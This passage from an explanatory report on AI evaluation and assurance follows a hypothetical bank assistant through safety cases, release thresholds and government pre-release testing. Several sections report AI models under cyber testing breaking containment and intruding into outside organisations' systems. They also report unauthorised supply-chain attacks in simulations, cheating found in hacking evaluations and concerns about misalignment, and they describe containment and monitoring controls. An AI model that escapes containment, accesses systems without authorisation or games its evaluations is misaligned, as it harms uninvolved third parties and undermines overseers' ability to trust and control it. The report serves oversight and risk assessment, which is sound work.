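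| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest level) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score prevents good results at one level from hiding a bad result at another, but it also means that the overall score can depend on the weakest evidence. The meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted test, where a small sample had a large effect. The average of the three levels would have been 4.16. People who used the meal planner for their own meals were fairly satisfied. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that these users may have missed errors that the experts saw, that the application may have handled automated prompts badly, or that the script may have been unrealistic. These explanations would call for different repairs, and the developer can't tell from the overall score which is right.

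The choice of average also affects the scores. NIST used the median, the middle value, of field testers' ratings instead of the mean. The TV guide got three ratings of 5.00, one of 1.67 and one of 0, so the median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. Using the mean for these ratings would have lowered the TV guide's overall score from 4.29 to 3.55.

The individual ratings are more informative than the score of 4.29. The zero was for revealing spoilers, while the fives were for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. So the field testers saw no spoilers but didn't find the application very useful. A bank whose assistant got these ratings would know to relax its filters or improve its answers.

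Expert judgement was also uncertain. The appendices to NIST (2025) cover 508 conversations, on which seven annotators made 1,582 annotations. When asked whether a rule had been broken, the annotators answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In a calibrated set, which aims to have annotators apply the rules alike, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Yeses made up 29% of definite answers in the first set and 18% in the second. The sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration might not explain the whole difference, but the gap is large enough that the bank should train its reviewers before relying on their counts.

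The pilot can't rank the three applications, because they did different jobs and the scores have no margins of error. The number of testers also limits the results, because a problem that none of 19 users encounters could still affect up to about 15% of users. NIST plans to work on measuring uncertainty and on giving some questions more weight than others. ARIA is not a certification programme, so an application can't pass or fail it.

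### Singapore's pilot: testing products already in use

NIST invented tasks to try out a method, whereas Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested products that companies were already deploying. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms.

Choosing what to test took much of the effort. Someone who understands banking has to decide which failures would hurt the bank's customers, then write or collect suitable questions. One participant, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Fairly AI, argued that non-technical staff have to take part. At the bank, these would include the complaints team, who know what customers misunderstand.

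Testers also learned to test the system's intermediate steps, not only its final answers. If the assistant quotes the wrong fee, it may have found the wrong line in the price list, or found the right line and misread it. The bank can see what to fix by testing each step separately.

Many testers used judge models because having people read thousands of replies is too slow and expensive. Like the network's guide, the pilot concluded that judge models need careful instructions and that their marks need regular checks against human ones. A judge that marks replies well on fees may mark them badly on tone, so the bank's staff would have to check both.

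Participants agreed more about what was missing. They wanted standards that would lead two testers examining the same system to the same result, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Some wanted the standards to specify even how to measure the accuracy of a summary or a translation. Participants also asked for accreditation for testers, and for cheaper tools that companies without AI specialists could use. Testing firms made several of these requests, and they would benefit if accreditation made customers more willing to hire them. But the demand for consistent results is still reasonable, because two red teams' findings have so little in common.

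The Foundation and IMDA drew on the pilot to prepare a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. At the time of the pilot's report, the kit covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. All four apply to the bank's assistant, but the kit did not cover mistaken actions, such as freezing the wrong card, which are perhaps the risk the bank should worry about most.

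### Why testers now have to contain the model

Testing a model's hacking ability is riskier than testing a meal planner, because the model has to attempt an attack and testers often remove safeguards to see what it can do. In 2026 three companies disclosed that models under test had reached other organisations' systems.

OpenAI went first, on 21 July. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI, explains that the company's models were running with reduced safeguards to allow full testing of cyber risks. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

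Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which the company published on 30 July, reported that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Two of the three hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them. The company found no evidence of lasting harm, took full responsibility, and suspended all cyber tests that might reach the public internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the count rose to four tests after a larger search of about 481 million transcripts, and that the same outside partner built all four.

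On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reported that it was the third such case in recent weeks.

Since these incidents, a competent test also has to protect people who never agreed to take part. Testers already worried about containment, partly because a model with internet access could look up the answers. Anthropic's experience also shows that someone has to check that the connection is off, rather than rely on the instructions given to the model or a partner's understanding of the set-up. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, so it seems likely that a company that doesn't search could have similar incidents without knowing.

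In September, the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord that asks developers to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. It also calls for internal checks and an outside assessor to see whether the controls work. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal duty.

OpenAI began tightening its own rules in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger security for its research systems, and SecurityWeek reported that the company was rearranging its networks so that a breach of one job could no longer open a route to the internet. On 18 November, OpenAI published fuller rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, alongside its work on safety cases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the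 rules for models still in research.

- Frontier models train without a connection to the internet.
- Three barriers surround them. The first limits what each model can touch, the second separates its work from the computer underneath, and the third cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet.
- Groups of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses in the barriers.
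- The company monitors everything that its frontier models produce. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.
- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It doesn't depend on individual researchers having built a stop function into their programs, and output also stops if the central system itself fails.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. In an incident on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access. A person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A faster switch would have saved little of this time. The automatic stop matters more because it removes the wait for a decision, but it works only if the monitoring detects the breach.

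OpenAI says it applies stricter controls in research than after release partly because a research model may not have finished its safety training. Experiments can also be much larger than ordinary use, and nobody reads each step. One experiment put 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem. Once employees start using a model for their daily work, the research controls no longer confine it, and it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies more on filters, monitoring and tests of the model's behaviour. The move from research to staff use is therefore an important decision, even though the public may not have heard of the model yet.

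Containment can make a test less realistic. A model without internet access lacks tools that a real attacker would have, so testers may underestimate its capabilities. An artificial network may also be easier to recognise as a test. Testers can build realistic copies of websites and company systems inside the contained environment, and their reports should list the tools and access the model lacked.

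The bank faces a smaller version of the same choice. Its red team will try to freeze strangers' cards, and some attempts may succeed. The bank should therefore connect the test assistant to invented customers and a copy of the card system, and confirm before the first attack that no real card will stop working.

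## From test results to a decision to release

When the bank's testers finish, they have the results of the fee test, a red-team report and notes from customers who tried the assistant. Someone still has to compare the results with a limit, allow for what the tests may have missed, and take responsibility for releasing the assistant or holding it back.

### Rules to set before the results arrive

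The bank's release policy already limits wrong fee answers to 1%. The bank needs to set its other limits before it sees any test results, because a manager who has already booked the advertising will look for reasons to accept an error rate of 1.3%. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers do this kind of work before a model's final training run, when it is less of a burden.

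Frontier developers also set thresholds for what a model can do. In the scheme described in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. At "High", the company must sufficiently reduce the risks before it releases the model. At "Critical", it must also have safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, because of its hacking ability. A developer can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold if it first meets the added requirements, but deciding whether the risks have been "sufficiently" reduced takes considerable judgement.

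A limit also needs a margin for error, which is why the bank could accept only four errors in 1,000 answers in its fee test. For dangerous capabilities, a developer can set an early-warning threshold well below the level it fears, since tests may miss some of a model's ability and the next model may be much better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are consistent, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. But a threshold is of little use as a trigger if people can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

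The bank's policy names someone who can refuse a release, but it matters who that is. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject their recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The leaders who study the evidence can't stop a release by themselves. The bank could give the decision to its head of operational risk, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, and let only the chief executive overrule it, in writing. It would also need someone who can switch off the card-freezing tool at any time, including nights and weekends.

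The bank's test file already holds the results, the versions it tested and the decision. AIUC, which sells the AIUC-1 certificate, proposed a fuller record in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That record would also state the limits on the system's use, the gaps in the evidence, the remaining risk, any conditions, the person who decided, and the changes that would reopen the decision. If the bank issued a new price list, it would have to repeat its fee test but not its card tests. Adding a tool for sending money would go beyond the assistant's approved use, so the bank would have to decide again.

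Companies can rewrite their own thresholds. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Anthropic's changes have drawn more criticism. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's framework abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A limit gives outsiders little protection if the company can relax it after a model fails it, though a rule from 2023 may well need changing. A company could keep most of the flexibility by applying new thresholds only to models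 it hasn't tested yet.

### A safety case for freezing cards

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It makes a claim, presents evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A list of test results lacks that explanation. If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, someone still has to argue that the tests resemble how customers will use it.

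Suppose the bank expects ten million conversations a month. It decides in advance to tolerate at most 50 unwanted freezes a month, in which the assistant freezes a card against its owner's wishes. The bank claims that the version it tested will stay within this limit when customers use it in the app. The first three steps below support that claim, and the fourth limits the damage if it is wrong.

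| Step | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The assistant can't freeze a stranger's card | The card system accepts only requests about the logged-in customer's own cards | A review of the permissions, and 500 failed attempts to get round them |
| 2. The person logged in is the customer | The app requires a fingerprint or passcode | The fraud team's records of stolen accounts |
| 3. The assistant freezes a card only when the customer wants it to | It behaved this way in realistic tests | 3,000 test conversations with no unwanted freezes |
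| 4. The bank can quickly reverse a mistake | Staff can unfreeze a card at any hour | Timed drills, including one at night |

Step 3 looks strong, since 3,000 conversations is a lot of testing, but it is the weakest part of the case.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

The arithmetic is the same as for the fee questions. If the true rate of unwanted freezes were 0.1%, the assistant would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent conversations without one (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At ten million conversations a month, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 unwanted freezes, 200 times the bank's limit.

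The true number might be zero, but the tests can't rule out several thousand. When no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To support a limit of 50 freezes a month, the bank would need about 600,000 test conversations without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or nearly 16,000 freezes a month.

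The trials also have to be independent. If the testers wrote 300 conversations and ran each one ten times, and each conversation went the same way every time, the bank has only 300 independent trials. The bound is then 1%, or 100,000 freezes a month.

Changing the design would be a cheaper way to repair step 3 than more testing. The app could show a button that reads "Freeze card ending 4417?", and the card system could act only when the customer presses it. The bank would then have to show that the button works and that customers read it before they press it, rather than that the model almost never misunderstands anyone. The bank already knows how to test a button, but some customers won't read it, so the step still needs evidence.

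### Why test conversations are seldom a random sample

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations the assistant will have, but those conversations don't exist before release. The bank can use old messages to its staff, but people may write differently to a machine, and the way they write may change again once they learn what it can do. Testers who invent messages tend to write clearly and ask about one thing at a time.

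A random sample would still contain too few of the people the bank worries about most. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 comes from a thief trying to see someone else's balance. There would be 5,000 such attempts a month, but a sample of 3,000 conversations would probably include only one or two. The bank should test its defenses against these attacks separately. If 300 realistic attacks all fail, the same shortcut gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, or 50 successful attacks a month.

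Even that figure may be too low, because attacks, unlike customers' misunderstandings, can be coordinated. A thief who finds an attack that works will repeat it and may sell it to others. The failure rate can then rise sharply without any change to the assistant.

### Unable to cause harm, or prevented from causing it

In a safety case, an organization can argue that a system is unable to cause a harm, or that it could cause the harm but safeguards would prevent it. The bank's assistant can't send money because it has no tool for that. It could recommend shares, so the bank relies on a filter to stop it from doing so.

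For frontier models, inability usually means that the model lacks a skill. An argument from inability is attractive because it holds even if every filter fails, but it no longer applies when a more capable model arrives or when someone gets more out of the old one with better tools. An argument from safeguards can still hold after the model improves, provided the safeguards withstand attackers. The developer needs evidence from serious attacks to show that they do. Developers also argue that a model could cause a particular harm but has no tendency to do so. Behavioural tests are weaker evidence for this if the model can recognise them.

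Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses all of these arguments in its section on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The next three claims are about how likely misalignment is and how much harm to expect from it. Two more are about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less confident about these, and considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if a model's misalignment is both unknown and pervasive. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

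In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

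The review was fairly light because the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led to minor changes but did not affect the conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for agreeing matters more than their agreement. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the argument, and Anthropic can't assume the conclusion still holds. Jurkovic and colleagues also doubt the methods, which matters because a finding of low risk means little if the same methods would have produced it when the risk was high.

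### A review at each stage

OpenAI wants written safety arguments well before release. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which models misbehaved. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" but doubts that they can easily match the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

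In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases into its own process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The safety case has to change at each stage, because staff use removes the containment that protects people during research, and public release adds the risk of misuse by a very large number of people.

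The bank could release the assistant in stages to gather evidence that its tests couldn't supply. Suppose it keeps the original design, without the button, and gives the assistant to a random 1% of customers for a month. They have about 100,000 conversations. Based on the 3,000 clean tests, the bank should expect no more than about 100 unwanted freezes. If there are none, the upper bound on the rate of unwanted freezes falls to 0.003%, which would still mean up to 300 a month once every customer has the assistant. A second month with 10% of customers adds a million conversations. If those are clean too, the bound for all customers falls to about 27 a month, within the limit of 50.

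Staged release shows the bank how real customers talk to the assistant, so it no longer has to guess. But the bank must find out about every unwanted card freeze, and thieves may wait until more people have the assistant. Staged release suits a bank better than a developer worried about catastrophe. The bank's first stage might annoy 100 people whose cards are frozen by mistake, but they can use their cards again within minutes, whereas a developer can't let a few catastrophes happen to learn how often they occur.

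### When developers argue their own case

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to judge that evidence generously. People writing a safety case are prone to it because they start from the conclusion they need. The bank's project team might spend two months gathering evidence that the assistant is safe and only one afternoon looking for ways it could be unsafe. The finished case could then look complete while leaving out a danger that nobody considered.

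In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as negative. This single error is weak evidence of bias. METR's larger criticism was that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

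From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. That evidence emerged after the model's release, so it could not have justified releasing the model.

The simplest remedy is to have someone else challenge the case. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review by two colleagues and an outside review by METR. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by its own model, Claude, which might catch mistakes but is hardly independent. For banks, AIUC recommends that a team separate from development and operation challenge the tests and thresholds, and that internal auditors then check whether the controls work. The bank could also ask one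 reviewer to use the same evidence to argue that the assistant is not safe enough.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that outside investigators should form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, rather than start by checking developers' cases. Cotra's reasons are that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the investigators too.

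This deals with confirmation bias more directly because the developer no longer chooses the questions, but it works only as far as the developer allows publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

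Cotra's objection applies much less to the bank. Unwanted freezes are easy to define and count, and customers will complain about them, so a case that the bank writes and a separate team attacks is probably good enough. Nobody can yet count misalignment failures in frontier models this way, and a developer's safety case is closer to a set of hypotheses. The developer should still write one, because it knows the system best and critics need specific claims to attack. METR's reviewers could separate Anthropic's argument about capabilities from its argument about safeguards and say which one they believed.

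## Testing by governments before release

Government testers can find out what intelligence agencies have learned about hostile states' hackers or weapons programmes. A private reviewer such as METR can study what a developer shows it, but doesn't normally have this intelligence. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, gave access to such intelligence as a reason for states to run their own evaluations.

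Suppose intelligence officers learn that a hostile group wants to break into a particular make of pump controller used in waterworks. Government testers can build a simulated waterworks with that controller and see how far an unreleased model gets in attacking it. A private tester probably wouldn't think to test that controller, and the officers couldn't tell them about the threat.

Government testers need access to the model some weeks before release, preferably with fewer safeguards. They report to the developer, which decides what to fix, and to their own government, which may need to warn operators of infrastructure such as waterworks. The public may learn very little. techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep its methods and detailed results confidential to prevent manipulation. For instance, a developer that had seen a test for threats to waterworks could train a model to do badly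 on it.

In most of these arrangements, the testers can't block a release. The European Commission is an exception because it can restrict a model's access to the EU market.

### The American centre

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. It then tested two of these models jointly with the UK's AISI. *Updates on AISI's work* lists the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later.

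In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dropping "safety" signalled a change of purpose. Lutnick wanted the centre to be the industry's main contact in government, focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign models. Voluntary testing continued. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* recounts that in October 2025 both companies reported working with CAISI and AISI to strengthen their safeguards.

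In 2026 the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By then it was losing influence to the security agencies. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. Lutnick had already invited those two advisers to help run the centre. The division of work may change again, because Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

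### The order of 2 June 2026

Security agencies became involved because of hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the treasury secretary called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump then cancelled a 21 May signing ceremony for an executive order on AI because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without ceremony on 2 June. The final order requests up to 30 days' access to developers' models, whereas an earlier draft had requested 90, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

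The order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a four-step process.

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models cross it. These are "covered frontier models".
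2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with rules to protect its secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Most news reports described the 30 days as a period before public release, but in the order's text they come before release to the trusted partners. The public may therefore wait much longer than 30 days, but many partners could have access to a dangerous model by then. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had added 150 organisations to the group that could use Mythos.

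Every step is voluntary for developers, and the order prohibits its use to create a licence or any other compulsory approval. If testers found that a model could black out a city, they could warn the developer and the electricity company, but the government would need some other law or the developer's agreement to stop the release.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The White House did not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

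Part of the framework leaked, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models (those the developer doesn't let others download) that combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

Leaving out open models is a large gap, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. AISI estimated in 2026 that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Testing closed models still gives defenders about half a year's warning of what anyone will be able to download, but it can't show whether a particular open model has weak safeguards, or none.

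The White House has kept the framework's text secret, although the order classifies only the hacking tests and the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official who justified this by saying that the government needn't broadcast everything that is unclassified. That explains why the White House was free to withhold the text, but not what harm publishing it would do.

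In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. But they argued that the public can't oversee a process it can't read, and that Congress needs the text while it writes its own AI law. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could help those companies shape the market and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

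On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there were still no explicit public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

Most of what is publicly known about the government's use of early access comes from anonymous officials and leaks. In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a government can choose a model's first users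 without approving its release. But the order describes joint selection, which is quite different from the administration dictating the choice.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, concentrates on the most capable general-purpose models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it also tests some open models to see how fast abilities spread. It tests hacking ability with short puzzles and with simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish.

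AISI also examines what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI now publishes many such findings about named models, some of them unflattering, but withholds details that would help someone cheat on its tests or carry out an attack.

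Government testers, like companies, have trouble containing models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a hacking test, because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how it designs tests. Most testing had resumed by 1 October. The public knows about the incident because AISI chose to report it, and might never find out about a similar one in a classified American test.

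AISI's greater weakness is that it can't make anyone hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but point out that it depends on the companies' goodwill.

Testing before release also depends on the goodwill of the White House, which in September asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month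 that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode was short, but a new model's entire testing period can last only a few weeks.

The next day the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its views on good practice in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI thinks that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and it puts particular weight on risks that now appear during development, before there is anything to release. Any pre-release testing can come too late for these risks, because a model that escapes during training can do damage before the government's 30 days begin.

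AISI wants to develop its practices with companies and other governments, and hopes they will later inform formal standards. It is not seeking to make any of these practices compulsory. AISI relies on developers' goodwill, so it has reason not to threaten them, but this approach leaves open what happens when a developer ignores its advice.

In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to halt their deployment. The committee observed that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. A law would help only to a degree, because most major developers are in the United States and China. If Parliament made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, a developer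 could release it everywhere else first.

### Testing together

AISI and the American centre still work together. In July 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

A wider group of institutes runs joint exercises through the international network that wrote the guide to benchmarks. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and, like its American member, has since dropped "safety" from its name. Its July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cyberattacks. The participants ran public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models, more to learn how to test agents than to find the best model.

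That was a sensible aim, because testers can easily get different results from the same model. AISI has found that an agent's apparent capability changes when it is allowed to use more computing. An institute that stops each attempt after an hour may therefore see only failures on tasks where another institute, allowing ten hours, sees successes.

Joint testing can spread scarce expertise and expose such differences. It is less useful if the institutes share their methods from the start, because they may then miss the same flaws. They could test separately first and then compare results, which would also let them use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws both had missed.

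### Secret tests and secret rules

The case for government testing is strongest for hacking and weapons, where classified knowledge can change what a tester tries. It is much weaker for ordinary applications. The bank would learn almost nothing about its assistant from the NSA's tests, even if it could read the results, because the NSA is not checking whether the assistant gets overdraft fees right. The bank might benefit instead from access to covered models, which it could use to look for security flaws in its own systems. The order mentions community banks among the organisations that could get this access.

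It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, but not the rules on how long the government has a model, who may see the findings and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Knowing these rules would not help an attacker, and keeping them secret mainly makes it harder to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Juan Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time.

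The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and take no money from developers. These centres would probably catch technical mistakes, but they depend on contracts from the Department of Defense, to which the NSA belongs, so they seem less likely to say that the agency had singled out a company unfairly. The federation also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would cost little and address that concern more directly.

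Testers may also become too close to the companies. AISI needs access to each developer's next model, so it has a reason to go easy on the current one. Its report on Astra is some evidence that it resists this pressure, though outsiders can't see what it decided not to publish.

Thirty days is probably enough for automated hacking tests, but an uplift study with volunteers could easily take longer. Suppose a developer gives testers a model on 1 March and plans to give it to partners on the 31st. The testers need a few days to connect it to their tools and perhaps two weeks to run the attacks. They also have to check the records for cheating, which AISI found in every one of its hacking evaluations. If they report a serious flaw on the 25th, the developer has six days to fix it, which leaves little time to check the fix.

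The 90 days in the earlier draft would have helped testers, but the delay would have hurt companies racing to release their models. Earlier access may be better. The order already lets developers approach the government about models still under development, so testers could run the slower tests on an early version and use the last 30 days to check what has changed.

None of this helps if a developer declines to take part, and the public can't currently tell who has declined. The government could fix that without revealing any tests by publishing a short entry for each covered model that says how long it was tested, what kind of access testers had, and whether any serious finding was unresolved at release.

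## What an outside audit examines and how sure it can be

A government tester can find that an unreleased model is able to break into simulated networks. The test won't show whether the developer saw warning signs during training, whether anyone acted on them, or whether the company's public account of the model is true. An audit also covers these questions. The auditor examines the organisation and its controls, and compares what the company has told people with its records.

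At the bank, a tester would ask the assistant 1,000 questions about fees, while an auditor would check who chose the questions, whether anyone removed the awkward ones, whether the manager who approved the release had seen the results, and whether anyone retested the assistant after last month's change to its instructions.

In the public version of its August risk report, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"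 would have told readers more. The public sentence may have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to doubling its pace. Testing the model could not have revealed this difference between the two versions of the report.

### What a frontier audit would cover

Developers tend to describe outside assessment more narrowly. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, third parties can support both stages of a company's own risk assessment, measuring what a model can do and checking the safeguards. They can confirm the company's claims, bring independent methods and supply expertise it lacks.

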